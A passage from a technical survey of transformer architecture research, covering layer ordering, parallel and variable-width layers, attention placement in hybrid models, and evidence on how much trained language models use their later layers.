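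Surefire-1B and LLaMA-3.2-1B differ by 0.001 in loss and by less than one percentage point in accuracy on eight of the nine tasks. On the ninth, CoQA, where models answer a series of questions about a passage, Surefire-1B scores 52.7% and the LLaMA design 48.7%. The two models differ in width, ratio and the sharing of keys and values, so the cause is unclear.

Cheng and colleagues made a more deliberate comparison. They stopped training their Engram model early, when its loss matched the 1.63 of the fully trained model with experts alone, and then gave both the same further training on long texts:

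| Test on texts of about 32,000 tokens | Experts only (%) | Experts and Engram (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Find one planted item | 100.0 | 97.6 |
| Find several planted items | 84.2 | 97.0 |
| Follow a chain of variable assignments | 77.0 | 87.2 |
| List the most frequent words | 73.0 | 98.6 |

The Engram model was slightly worse on the easiest test and much better on the other three. Cheng and colleagues think the table frees attention from handling short phrases, which leaves more of it for distant text. This is plausible, but the scores alone can't confirm it. The Engram model also predicted long books better after the extra training, so the two models had equal loss only on the earlier, shorter texts.

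None of the nine tasks that Bian and colleagues used isolates copying, following long chains of dependent steps, or combining two stored facts. A ratio near 1 could improve copying by adding heads, or harm factual recall by removing neurons, without visibly changing the average loss. Checking this would require testing these abilities separately in models that differ only in their ratio.

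## The order of layers and their size at different depths

A designer can move attention and MLP parameters to different depths without changing the total number of either. The standard transformer, introduced in 2017, alternates attention and MLP sublayers and gives every layer the same size. For years, few researchers tested alternatives.

### Sublayers in random order

Press, Smith and Levy (2019), in *Improving Transformer Models by Reordering their Sublayers*, trained 20 models on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text, each with 16 attention and 16 MLP sublayers in a random order. Five runs of the ordinary alternating model had an average perplexity of 18.65. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. Seven of the 20 shuffled models did at least as well as this average, and the worst had a perplexity of 20.74, only 11% higher.

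The better models tended to have more attention in the lower half of the stack and more MLPs in the upper half. Press and colleagues therefore designed a "sandwich" order, which starts with k attention sublayers, ends with k MLPs and alternates in between. With four sublayers of each kind and k = 2, the order is

A A · A M A M · M M

where A is attention and M an MLP. For the 16-layer model, k = 6 gave an average perplexity of 17.98 over five runs, with the same number of parameters and the same training time. The sandwich order also helped on a corpus of books. On one of two character-level datasets, it lowered the loss slightly, from 0.975 to 0.968 bits per character. On the other, the difference was within the variation between runs of the ordinary model, and in translation there was no clear effect. Press and colleagues could not explain why the order helped where it did.

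They also tested the extreme case, with all 16 attention sublayers before all 16 MLPs. Its perplexity was 18.82, about the same as the alternating model's. This is surprising because no attention sublayer comes after an MLP, so nothing an MLP computes at one position can reach another in the same pass. In the standard account of factual recall, MLPs retrieve facts at the subject's position and attention then carries one of them to the end of the prompt. The extreme model would instead have to bring the subject to the last position and look up the fact there. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for permutations couldn't run in this order either, since it repeatedly fetches a result and combines it with another.

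So average loss on Wikipedia text gives little reason to alternate the sublayers. Press and colleagues didn't test tasks that require a model to move computed results between positions several times, so the order may still matter for those.

### Parallel layers

Instead of reordering the two sublayers, a designer can run them at the same time. Leaving out normalisation, a standard layer with input x computes

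x + A(x) + M(x + A(x))

and a parallel layer computes

x + A(x) + M(x)

The MLP in a parallel layer can run at the same time as attention. If attention takes 2 milliseconds and the MLP takes 6, the layer takes 6 milliseconds instead of 8, provided the hardware can run both at full speed simultaneously. Running them in parallel saves at most half the time, when both take equally long. The Pythia models use parallel layers.

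The disadvantage is that an MLP can't use what the attention sublayer has written until the next layer. If a head in layer 5 copies "cat" into the stream at "it", the MLP of layer 5 can use this information in a standard model, but in a parallel model the MLP of layer 6 is the first that can. A chain of k attention steps, each followed by an MLP step, therefore takes k standard layers but 2k parallel ones. The induction circuit needs no extra layer, because its second head reads the first head's output directly. But the two-layer construction for matching longer patterns uses an MLP between two attention sublayers, so it would need a third layer.

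Some layers of a trained model depend more than others on the MLP receiving attention's output within the same layer. *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (2026) ranks layers by how much the MLP's output changes when attention updates its input first. In GPT-2 models and Mistral, converting the least sensitive layers to the parallel form preserved quality much better than converting random layers or the most sensitive ones, for the same estimated time saving. These models were trained with sequential layers, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model trained with parallel layers would adapt to the MLP receiving attention's output one layer later.

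Complete layers are harder to run in parallel than consecutive MLPs. *FFN Fusion* (2025) merges consecutive MLPs in parts of a model where attention has been removed. In a 49-billion-parameter model, complete layers depended more strongly on one another than these MLPs did.

### Why attention alone makes positions alike

Another possible reason to alternate is that stacked attention layers might fail without MLPs between them. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) proved that, under certain conditions, the vectors at all positions quickly become the same in a stack of attention layers with neither MLPs nor residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output). This is called rank collapse, because a matrix with identical rows has rank one.

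Attention replaces each vector with a weighted average, and averaging tends to reduce differences. The differences shrink faster and faster because the weights also become alike. Let R be the part of the vectors that differs between positions. Two positions get different outputs only if they weight the text differently. Once we remove the terms that the softmax ignores or that are the same for every position, the scores differ only through

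R W_Q W_Kᵀ Rᵀ / √dₖ

This contains R twice, so if R is small, the attention weights of two positions differ only by an amount of order R². The model applies these weights to vectors that themselves differ only by R, which leaves a difference of order R³ in the output:

new difference ≤ c × (old difference)³

The constant c depends on the size of the weight matrices. If c is 1 and the difference starts at 0.5, it is at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 10⁻⁸ after three. The bound guarantees collapse only when the weights and initial differences are small enough, but Dong and colleagues observed collapse more widely in experiments.

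Residual connections are the main protection, since they give the original vectors a path around every attention sublayer. The theorem about them is weak because it shows only that some choices of weights preserve the differences. The simplest example sets every value matrix to zero, so attention does nothing. The experiments are more convincing. When Dong and colleagues removed the residual connections from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, all three collapsed rapidly.

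MLPs can slow the collapse by stretching the remaining differences between token representations, but they do not change the cubic form of the bound. They didn't seem to help in the three models tested without residual connections. However, this wasn't a fair test, because the MLPs received inputs unlike those they were trained on.

The extreme model of Press and colleagues fits this account, since it had 16 attention sublayers in a row but kept its residual connections and trained well. Rank collapse therefore explains why transformers need residual connections better than it explains why attention and MLPs alternate. Alternation may still be useful, because *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* reports that in trained models attention makes the representations at different positions more similar and the MLP often restores their diversity.

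Dong and colleagues also split the output of small attention models into paths that, in each layer, either pass through one head or bypass attention. On three tasks, such as sorting letters, paths through a single head carried much of the predictive power, while long paths did little better than guessing. They conclude that a transformer behaves like a collection of shallow networks. But a path's length counts only the heads that information passes through as it is copied. Even on a short path, the attention weights still depend on earlier layers, which is how the previous-token head influences an induction head.

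### Wide early MLPs

Two papers from June 2026 kept the usual order and changed the size of the layers. Their advice seems to conflict.

Bayat, Behrouz and Courville (2026), in *Tapered Language Models*, varied only the inner width of the MLPs. They divided the layers of a 440-million-parameter model into three groups and made the MLPs in one group wider at the expense of the others, without changing the total number of parameters:

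| Widest MLPs | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None, all equal | 16.28 |
| Early layers | 15.96 |
| Middle layers | 16.61 |
| Late layers | 17.29 |

They then replaced the three steps with smooth curves. In the best version, layer l of L, counted from zero, has an inner width of

w × (1 + ½ cos(πl / (L − 1)))

where w is the usual inner width. The first MLP is 1.5 times as wide as usual and the last half as wide. This reduced the perplexity to 14.44.

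The size of this gain is uncertain. A straight line between the same two widths gave a perplexity of 15.96, although its layer widths differ from those of the cosine schedule by at most 11% of w. A steeper S-shaped curve gave 16.12. The cosine curve lies between these two in nearly every layer, yet its perplexity was at least 1.5 points lower than either. The comparison gives one value per schedule and no variation between runs, so it needs replication.

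The gains in larger models were much smaller. Bayat and colleagues used the cosine schedule in an ordinary transformer and three other architectures, each at 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Average accuracy on eight tasks improved in all eight comparisons, which is good evidence that the schedule helps. The mean improvement was 0.55 percentage points at 760 million parameters and 0.27 at 1.3 billion, although they conclude that the benefit does not fade with size.

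The proposed explanation is that late MLPs add less new information. In GPT-2 models, the outputs of late MLPs align more closely with the existing direction of the residual stream. This fits the results, but the measurements come from models with layers of equal size and do not show that this alignment causes the gain.

### Narrow layers three quarters of the way up

Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) varied the width of whole layers, including attention, in *Variable-Width Transformers*. The residual stream keeps a fixed width. A narrow layer reads and writes only some of the stream's components, and the rest pass by unchanged until a wider layer uses them again.

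In the chosen design, width falls by a constant factor per layer until three quarters of the way up the stack, where it is 30% of the usual width. It then rises until the last layer is as wide as the first. Keeping the parameter count unchanged requires the first and last layers to be nearly twice as wide as usual.

Wu and colleagues trained models whose first and last layers were wider than the middle ones. The models had 200 million to 2 billion parameters, except for a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion. Their loss was 0.016 to 0.039 lower than that of models with the same number of parameters and layers of equal width. At 500 million parameters, the shape with wide ends also did better than models that became steadily wider, became steadily narrower or were widest in the middle.

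Varying the width of layers also saves memory, because a layer's parameters grow with the square of its width, while its stored keys and values grow only in proportion to the width. Two layers of widths 7 and 1 have as many parameters as two of width 5, since 49 + 1 = 25 + 25, but their average width is only 4. Wu and colleagues' models stored 10% to 11% fewer keys and values and needed 2.5% to 4.6% less training compute. The paper's headline figure of 22% less compute is an estimate, based on fitted curves, for matching the loss of the ordinary 2-billion-parameter model. The compute figures are counts of operations, but layers of many different sizes would need new software to run efficiently.

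Both papers report perplexity on WikiText, a standard set of Wikipedia articles:

| Design | Parameters | Equal layers | Changed layers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tapered MLPs | 760 million | 21.86 | 21.42 | 2.0% |
| Tapered MLPs | 1.3 billion | 17.39 | 17.17 | 1.3% |
| Variable layer width | 2 billion | 16.96 | 16.32 | 3.8% |

The models differ in size and training data, so the table can't show which design is better.

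### Do the two results conflict?

The two designs are more alike than their descriptions suggest. The next table gives the approximate percentage of a model's MLP parameters in each quarter of the stack, calculated from their width schedules. The last row assumes 40 layers, as in Wu and colleagues' largest models, and ignores small adjustments at the embeddings.

| Design | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Last quarter |
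|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal layers | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Tapered MLPs | 36 | 30 | 20 | 14 |
| Variable layer width | 53 | 15 | 4 | 28 |

The tapered model and the variable-width model both have about two thirds of their MLP parameters in the first half of the stack. They differ at the end, where the tapered model has its smallest MLPs and the variable-width model returns to its full width.

Wu and colleagues' steadily narrowing models did worse than those with wide ends, but this doesn't refute tapering, which reduces only the number of MLP neurons in later layers. The narrow late layers in Wu and colleagues' design also have shorter attention heads and can access only part of the residual stream. These limits could do more harm near the output, where the model has to turn everything it has gathered into a prediction. Bayat and colleagues never tested models with wide MLPs at both ends.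 An experiment that varied only the MLPs' inner width and included this shape could settle the question. For now, the case for larger early MLPs is fairly good, while the case for small MLPs at the very end is weaker.

Other results are harder to reconcile with tapering. Ikeda and colleagues (2025) removed the MLPs from some layers and enlarged them in others, and found that enlarging those in the middle of the stack mostly worked best. Bayat and colleagues point out that enlarging the early ones worked best in that study's deepest models. The sandwich order also runs against tapering, since it has more MLPs near the top. But it also moves attention layers toward the bottom, so its gain may come from the early attention rather than the late MLPs.

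Variable width may also affect how easily we can interpret a model. Wu and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter model had more MLP neurons active at once than the ordinary model, and it used them more evenly. This may use parameters efficiently, but each output also mixes more values, which could make individual neurons less informative. Tapering could make interpretation harder for a different reason, because it removes neurons from the late layers, where Shabalin and Piotrowski found them a good starting point for interpretation. Neither paper tested whether its models were harder to interpret.

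### Where to put attention in a hybrid model

Many recent models are hybrids that replace most attention layers with recurrent layers. A recurrent layer processes the text one token at a time and keeps only a summary of fixed size, called its state. This reduces the compute needed for long texts, but the layer can't retrieve an exact earlier token unless its state has preserved it. Designers therefore keep some attention layers and have to decide where to put them.

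Designers of hybrid models, which combine attention and recurrent layers, have usually tuned the ratio of the two and placed the attention layers at fixed intervals. *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (Cooper, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that attention makes up one in every eight layers in Jamba and one in every four in Kimi Linear, Olmo Hybrid and Qwen3.8-Next.

Cooper and colleagues proved that no order of attention and recurrent layers is best for every task. For each order, they constructed a task that it can solve with less memory than any other order of the same depth. The difference in memory is large if the other order lacks the required alternation between the two types. If its only shortfall is too few layers of one type in a row, the difference is a constant factor.

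A two-layer example shows why. The text contains a list of m items, then a number q, then a long stretch of filler. At the end, the model must return item q. If attention comes first, it can look up item q at the position where q appears, and the recurrent layer only has to carry that item through the filler, which takes about log m bits. If the recurrent layer comes first, it reads the list before q appears and has to store the whole list, much as Alice had to send all her bits in the proof about induction.

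The argument assumes that attention covers only a limited window. If it covered the whole text, an attention layer placed second could use the number q from the recurrent layer to look up item q. The bound therefore doesn't apply directly to hybrids with full attention.

In experiments, Cooper and colleagues gave small models the same total memory for attention windows and recurrent states. For one task, they divided the text into segments. At each boundary, the model had to look eight tokens back, and at the end it had to return the last token found this way that belonged to a given half of the vocabulary. Of the 16 possible four-layer orders, 11 have an attention layer somewhere before a recurrent one. All 11 reached 100% accuracy, even in their worst run. The best runs of the other five orders, with A for attention and R for recurrent, were:

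| Order | A A A A | R A A A | R R A A | R R R A | R R R R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 87 | 71 | 52 | 35 | 13 |

A different task requires two lookups separated by filler. Five-layer models that contained an attention-recurrent-attention sequence scored 80% to 100% on it, while the others scored 48% to 84%. For selective copying, which requires a model to pick out and reproduce the relevant tokens, the recurrent layer had to come first.

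Cooper and colleagues also tested eight-layer models on recalling a value from a two-token key. Models with all their attention layers at the start did better than those with all of them at the end, and a few attention layers were enough. A simple classifier could read the answer from the stream much better after the first attention layer. In such tasks, attention seems to help most when it finds information early and recurrent layers then carry it forward.

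In language models, however, Bae and colleagues (2026) found that hybrids with attention in the early layers did worse than models with only one type of layer, and that the middle was the best place for attention. According to Cooper and colleagues, this was the only study before theirs to vary the position of attention in hybrids. Ordinary text requires many operations at once, so an order that suits one lookup task may be a poor choice for a general model.

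Placing attention layers at fixed intervals avoids the worst errors. Two groups, each with three recurrent layers followed by one attention layer, give the order R R R A R R R A. This order contains attention before recurrent, recurrent before attention, and the sequence needed for two lookups, so Cooper and colleagues' small experiments give no reason to think that production models lack one of these basic orders. Models with fixed spacing don't show whether the same number of attention layers would work better if most were early, in the middle or late. Testing each placement requires its own training run, and the largest models in Cooper and colleagues' experiments have only eight layers.

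## Whether trained models use their extra layers

The constructions so far show what a stack of layers can compute with suitable weights, but not whether ordinary training produces models whose later layers build on the results of earlier ones. A model's effective depth is the number of layers that do this, and it can be well below the total number of layers.

Early evidence came from removing layers. In 2024, Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers with little effect on its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, although its performance on mathematics fell. In the same year, Lad and colleagues found that removing a layer or swapping two neighbouring layers did little harm almost anywhere except at the two ends of the stack. But a model can keep its score after losing a layer it normally uses, because other layers can take over that layer's function, as backup heads do.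 To learn what a layer contributes, researchers have to measure what it adds to the residual stream and which later layers depend on it.

### Why a late sublayer changes the stream so little

Part of the answer follows from the Pre-LN design. Each sublayer reads a normalised copy of the stream, so its output doesn't automatically grow when the stream does. Suppose every sublayer adds a vector of length 1 in a new direction, at right angles to everything already there. By Pythagoras' theorem, the length of the stream after n additions is

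√(1² + 1² + … + 1²) = √n

The fourth sublayer adds its vector to a stream of length √3, changing it by more than half its length. By the hundredth sublayer, the stream has a length of √99, or 9.95, so the new vector changes it by only about a tenth. The last of the 160 sublayers in Llama 3.1 70B would change it by 8%. Researchers call this effect dilution.

Training could compensate by giving later layers larger weights. However, Csordás and colleagues point out that most developers train with weight decay, which discourages this by penalizing large weights.

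Late layers can still affect the output despite dilution. A small addition can change which of two words with nearly equal scores ranks higher, and a later head can respond strongly to a small component of the stream if the head's weights match that component.

### What the second half of Llama 3.1 70B does

Csordás and colleagues ran the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They compared the length of the vector each layer adds to the residual stream with the length of the stream itself. The ratio stayed roughly constant in the first half of the stack, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers. The drop was largest for attention. Dilution alone would cause a gradual decline, so the sudden drop must come from something the model learned.

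The direction of the additions changed at the same place. Csordás and colleagues measured it by the cosine similarity between each addition and the stream, which is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. After a few early layers, most additions in the first half pointed partly against the stream, which suggests that these layers erase information. From the middle onwards, the additions pointed partly along the stream and strengthened what was already there. This measure can miss new information, because when a layer erases one feature and writes another, only the erasure shows.

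To see which layers depend on one another, they skipped one layer s and measured how this changed the addition of each later layer l:

effect(s, l) = ‖Δₗ − Δ̄ₗ‖ / ‖Δₗ‖

Here Δₗ is what layer l adds in a normal run, Δ̄ₗ is what it adds when layer s is skipped, and the double bars denote vector length. The reported value is the largest over all tokens and problems, so that even a rare dependence would show. Skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed what later layers added, but skipping one in the second half had little effect on them. Yet the late layers mattered about as much as the early ones for the model's predictions, so the late layers seem to contribute to the output largely independently of one another.

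In a variant of this test, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at positions up to a certain point in the text and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect, apart from a few near the top. Some of this decline with depth is unavoidable, since no attention sublayer reads the last layer's output. But a layer just above the middle has nearly 40 attention sublayers above it that could carry its results to later positions, and they hardly do so.

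The final measurement on these problems used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the stream at an intermediate layer, as if the model ended there. From about the middle of the stack, these predictions moved steadily towards the final ones, and their five most probable tokens increasingly matched the final five. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the probabilities for the next token. The logit lens detects only information already in the form the output matrix uses, so it would be weak evidence on its own. The skipping tests don't have this limitation, and they also show a change at about the middle of the stack.

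The 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 behaved the same way, and the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen 3 showed a weaker form of the pattern. In Qwen 3 32B, by contrast, the early layers gathered information without building much on one another, and the model began to combine information across positions only around layer 40. One layer appeared to move most of the information from earlier positions at once. Interpretability researchers therefore can't assume that the important steps always happen in the first half of a model.

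### Harder problems do not use later layers

If a model solved a problem step by step within one forward pass, the later steps would need later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this by replacing the vector at one token with an average vector, one layer at a time, to see how deep into the stack the answer still depended on that token. In an arithmetic problem, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of the stack. The numbers needed for the last step did not matter at deeper layers than those needed for the first.

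For a broader comparison, they calculated a depth score,

d = Σ l·eₗ / Σ eₗ

where eₗ is the effect of skipping layer l on later layers or on the output at later positions. The score rises when later layers matter more. It stayed about the same across the difficulty levels of the MATH dataset and for questions that require more hops between facts. Each level was represented by only 20 examples, and an average over all layers could hide a change in a few of them. A hard mathematics problem may also need a longer written solution without requiring more computation for any one token of it.

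The flat score is consistent with the evidence that models look up two facts in sequence. When Llama 3 70B answered correctly in Biran and colleagues' tests, both the bridge and the answer became readable, on average, in the first half of its layers. The model can therefore take two dependent steps and still have the second half left to refine its prediction.

The same transformer design can learn to use its depth more flexibly. Csordás and colleagues trained a 244-million-parameter transformer from scratch on arithmetic, and in the examples they inspected, it used more layers for later steps. The effect was stronger when the loss covered only the answers, leaving out the unpredictable questions. Accuracy on multiplications and divisions longer than those in training was 48% with the answer-only loss and 41% when the loss included the questions. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on similar problems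 barely changed how it used its layers. This suggests that its original training on general text is responsible for its less flexible use of depth, but the evidence comes from a handful of inspected examples.

A follow-up from December 2025 asked whether larger size, training in long reasoning or harder tasks increase effective depth. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, compared Qwen 2.5 models with versions that DeepSeek had trained to write long chains of thought. They located the transition between the two parts of the stack in several ways. One was the layer where the cosine similarity turns positive. Another was the layer where the logit lens prediction has come halfway to the final one, measured from its greatest distance. The table gives the position of the transition as a fraction of the stack, on problems from the 2024 AIME,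 a mathematics contest for high-school students:

| Parameters | Layers | Cosine, base model | Cosine, reasoning model | Logit lens, base model | Logit lens, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Reasoning training made no consistent difference, so its benefit seems to come from the extra tokens the model writes rather than from deeper computation within a forward pass.

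Hu and colleagues also describe the fraction as stable across sizes, although by both measures it is somewhat higher in the larger models. Task difficulty had a small and inconsistent effect. In the 14-billion-parameter base model, the cosine transition rose from 0.58 on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text, to 0.65 on the harder AIME. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it was 0.61 on both.

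The results vary much more between the two measures than between models. One measure puts over a quarter of the 32-billion-parameter model's layers above the transition, and the other puts only 6% there. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. For one small model on GSM8K, the logit lens put the transition at the bottom of the stack. The claim that models underuse half of their layers is therefore roughly true of certain Llama models but does not hold in general.

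### Is a deep model a stretched shallow one?

Extra layers could add new kinds of computation or spread the same computation over smaller steps. To find out which, Csordás and colleagues tried to predict the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, from that of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28. They trained a separate linear map for each of the 1344 pairs of layers. Each layer of the larger model was easiest to predict from the layer at the same relative depth in the smaller one, so layer 24 of 48 would correspond to layer 14 of 28. If the larger model had done the same work in its first 28 layers and something new in the rest, each of those 28 layers would have best matched the layer with the same number.

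This is good evidence that these two models progress similarly overall, but it doesn't show that the deeper model computes nothing new. The test measures error relative to the whole vector, so a new result that takes up a small part of the stream would barely change the error, even if the answer depended on that result. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, which differ in width as well as depth.

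Deeper models do perform better. Csordás and colleagues fitted a regression to 132 models from a public leaderboard, predicting performance from depth, width and the MLPs' inner width. Depth had a highly significant positive effect, even after controlling for model family. The regression didn't include the amount or quality of training data, so some of the effect may be due to those. Still, a real benefit from depth is consistent with the layer measurements, since many small refinements can improve predictions without forming a longer chain of steps.

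### Averaging out errors over similar layers

How much should such refinements help? Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, propose that many layers act like repeated noisy estimates of the same change. Suppose each of L layers contributes 1/L of the required change, with an independent error in its estimate of typical size σ. The errors partly cancel, and the error of the total is σ/√L. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of this error:

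excess loss ∝ (σ/√L)² = σ²/L

Going from 40 to 80 layers would then halve the part of the loss that depth can reduce. Each further doubling would halve what is left, so returns would diminish quickly.

The other explanation that Liu and colleagues consider in detail is that layers follow a smooth path in small steps, like a numerical solution of a differential equation. In that case, the depth-dependent loss of a fully trained model should typically fall as 1/L³. They reproduced both cases in small networks without attention, training students with 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer teacher. When the teacher's layers had unrelated random weights, the loss fell roughly as 1/L. When the teacher repeated one layer, which makes the path smooth, the exponent rose to 3 during training.

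For language models, they fitted a formula with separate terms for width, depth and training data to 203 results from the Chinchilla experiments:

loss = c₁ / width^α + c₂ / depth^β + c₃ / data^γ + constant

The depth exponent β was 1.2 ± 0.3 and the width exponent was 0.98 ± 0.08. The depth exponent is close to what the averaging account predicts and far from 3. This alone doesn't establish that account, because undertrained students of the smooth teacher also had an exponent near 1. The size of the uncertainty is also unclear. When Liu and colleagues repeatedly resampled the same data, they got 1.01 ± 0.02, a far narrower range than in the original fit.

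In measurements of Pythia 410M, which has 24 layers, the first and last layers turned the residual stream by almost a right angle, while most middle layers turned it by about 0.45 radians (26 degrees). This held for 99.6% of tokens. For the rest, mostly the first tokens of documents, the stream stopped changing early. Across Pythia models, the average turn in the middle layers shrank roughly in proportion to 1/L, where L is the number of layers. Dilution alone would shrink it only in proportion to 1/√L, so individual layers do make smaller updates in deeper models. The directions of successive updates were also nearly unrelated, which fits independent errors better than a smooth path.

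Averaging can coexist with circuits whose parts must run in order. Liu and colleagues repeated causal tracing in Pythia 12B and again found an early group of layers that retrieves associations and a later group that extracts the answer. They suggest that extra layers mostly enlarge such groups and reduce the error within each. If so, a model could have a two-step or three-step circuit and still gain little sequential computation from another 40 layers. Their formula covers only average loss, and they did not derive it from first principles. They acknowledge that another mechanism could produce the same pattern.

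### Two designs that give late layers access to early results

If dilution is part of the problem, changing how layers pass on their results might make extra depth more useful. In *DepthBench*, published in September 2026, Wang and colleagues tested this with ten designs. They built each design in seven shapes, from shallow and wide to deep and narrow, with nearly the same number of parameters. The main models had about 400 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens. They tried several learning rates for most designs, so that a poorly chosen rate would not decide the comparison.

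*Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) describes the two most relevant designs as ways to store the outputs of earlier sublayers and read them back.

Attention residuals replace the sum in the stream with a weighted average. Let v₀ be the token's embedding and vᵢ the output of the i-th sublayer. The input to sublayer l is

α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + … + αₗ₋₁vₗ₋₁

where the weights α come from a softmax over the scores qₗ · Norm(vᵢ), and qₗ is a vector that sublayer l learns. This is attention over earlier sublayers instead of earlier positions. In Pre-LN, every earlier output enters the sum with weight 1, and the hundredth sublayer receives the third one's result as a small part of a long vector. With attention residuals, it can put nearly all its weight on that result. At 24 layers, the design adds only about 0.1 million parameters to a model of 405 million.

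Hyper-connections keep four residual streams, which form the columns of a matrix X. A sublayer reads a mixture of them and writes its output δ back in different proportions:

input = X r

new X = X M + δ wᵀ

The four numbers in r determine how much the sublayer reads from each stream, and the four in w determine how much it writes to each. The 4 × 4 matrix M mixes the streams between sublayers. r, w and M all depend partly on the token. A model can use them to keep an early result in a stream that few later sublayers write to, where it is less diluted.

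### Depth helps only some of the designs

The designs responded in opposite ways to greater depth at about the same parameter count:

| Design | Loss, 16 layers of width 1216 | Loss, 32 layers of width 896 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 2.759 | 2.782 | +0.023 |
| Full attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 | −0.033 |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | −0.030 |

With attention residuals and hyper-connections, the loss kept falling up to 70 layers of width 640. The deeper models had some advantage because they were narrower, so their vocabulary matrices used fewer parameters and left more for the layers (345 million at 70 layers, compared with 284 million at 16). But the trend persisted when Wang and colleagues held the layers at about 300 million parameters, which made the deeper models smaller in total. Pre-LN got worse with depth even though its deeper models also had more parameters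 in their layers.

Every model below a billion parameters had 16 attention heads, so the heads narrowed as the residual stream did. Their width fell from 76 at 16 layers to 40 at 70 layers, which limits the patterns each head can match. Part of Pre-LN's higher loss could therefore come from narrow heads rather than unused depth. But narrow heads can't explain the difference between the designs, since all the designs had the same head width at each model shape.

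Wang and colleagues repeated the skipping test on the 32-layer models, leaving out cases where the skipped layer was in the first quarter. About 1% of layer pairs showed a strong dependence with Pre-LN, compared with 16% with full attention residuals and 7% with hyper-connections. They then swapped pairs of layers, which changed the loss by more than 15% for about 8% of pairs with Pre-LN, 46% with attention residuals and 35% with hyper-connections.

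These figures suggest that the later layers of the two designs do more distinct work. But a swap will also disrupt a layer that has learned which earlier sublayers or streams to read from, because its sources have changed, so sensitivity to reordering can indicate fragile connections as well as deeper computation. When Wang and colleagues removed one layer at a time and tested the models on science questions, hyper-connections behaved much like Pre-LN, with only modest losses for most later layers.

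The gains could instead come from extra storage. A narrow stream has little room for intermediate results, and both designs add room. Hyper-connections hold four vectors of width d at each position, and full attention residuals keep every earlier output separately. Csordás and colleagues had already suggested that stream width might be an important bottleneck. The new designs may therefore do well in deep, narrow shapes because they remove the disadvantage of a narrow stream, rather than because they perform longer chains of dependent steps. The deeper models also predicted mathematics and science text better, but DepthBench includes no task with a known number of steps, such as composing permutations, that could distinguish the two explanations.

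The change also affects interpretability. In models with Pre-LN or hyper-connections, the logit lens prediction approaches the final one smoothly. With full attention residuals, it changes irregularly because a late sublayer can draw on an output from much earlier. A prediction read from the middle of such a model is a less reliable guide to its final output.

### Cheaper variants, larger models and hardware

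Full attention residuals have to keep every sublayer's output in memory, while a block version keeps only about eight partial sums. The block version's loss was lowest at 20 layers, at 2.715, and rose to 2.730 at 32. The model made little use of the running sum until it had saved the first block, and its early layers kept rereading the embedding. In the 32-layer model, this affected the first eight layers. A constrained version of hyper-connections, designed for stable training, also lost the benefit of greater depth and did best at 24 layers. Its mixing matrices average the four streams, and repeated averaging makes the streams alike, much as stacked attention makes positions alike.

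The block version at 20 layers nevertheless had a slightly lower loss than full attention residuals at 32 layers. A design can improve a model without making depth more valuable. Kimi K3 uses the block version and DeepSeek V4 uses a relative of hyper-connections, but this does not show that either model makes better use of its layers.

At 1.6 billion parameters, full attention residuals still benefited from depth, but hyper-connections no longer showed a clear improvement. One smaller model with hyper-connections had become unstable during training. Wang and colleagues suspect that hyper-connections need more careful learning-rate tuning as models grow, but this is untested because they used a single learning rate for all the 1.6-billion-parameter models. *Depth Memory* reports even lower perplexity at 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters with a third design, which stores earlier outputs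 in a fixed-size matrix. Two of its authors also worked on DepthBench, so it is not independent confirmation.

Extra depth takes more memory and computation even when the parameter count stays the same. Going from 16 layers of width 1216 to 70 layers of width 640 multiplies the stored keys and values by 2.3, because they grow in proportion to the number of layers times the width. The number of operations needed to read a 4096-token text rises from 3.0 to 4.4 trillion. Running time rises faster than the operation count, because layers must run one after another and chips process small matrices less efficiently. Full attention residuals needed the most memory, and hyper-connections took the most processing time. The deepest models would have a smaller advantage at equal training compute than at equal parameter count.

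### Rival laws for the best shape

If loss falls in inverse proportion to both width and depth, the best shape follows from a short calculation. With about 12Ld² parameters, minimising a/d + b/L at a fixed parameter count gives

d / L = a / 2b

The best aspect ratio is then the same at every size, so width and depth should grow in proportion. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, estimate from the Chinchilla data that this ratio is about 64. At any ratio between about 20 and 180, the loss that training can reduce is less than 5% above its minimum, which agrees with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that shape matters little.

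Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, propose that the best depth grows with training compute to the power 0.12 and the best width to the power 0.34. With 100 times more compute, the best model would be 1.7 times as deep and 4.8 times as wide. Under Liu and Gore's law, both would grow by a factor of about 2.2. Fahim and Karim attribute the limit on depth to weak gradients in the early layers, which leave those layers poorly trained.

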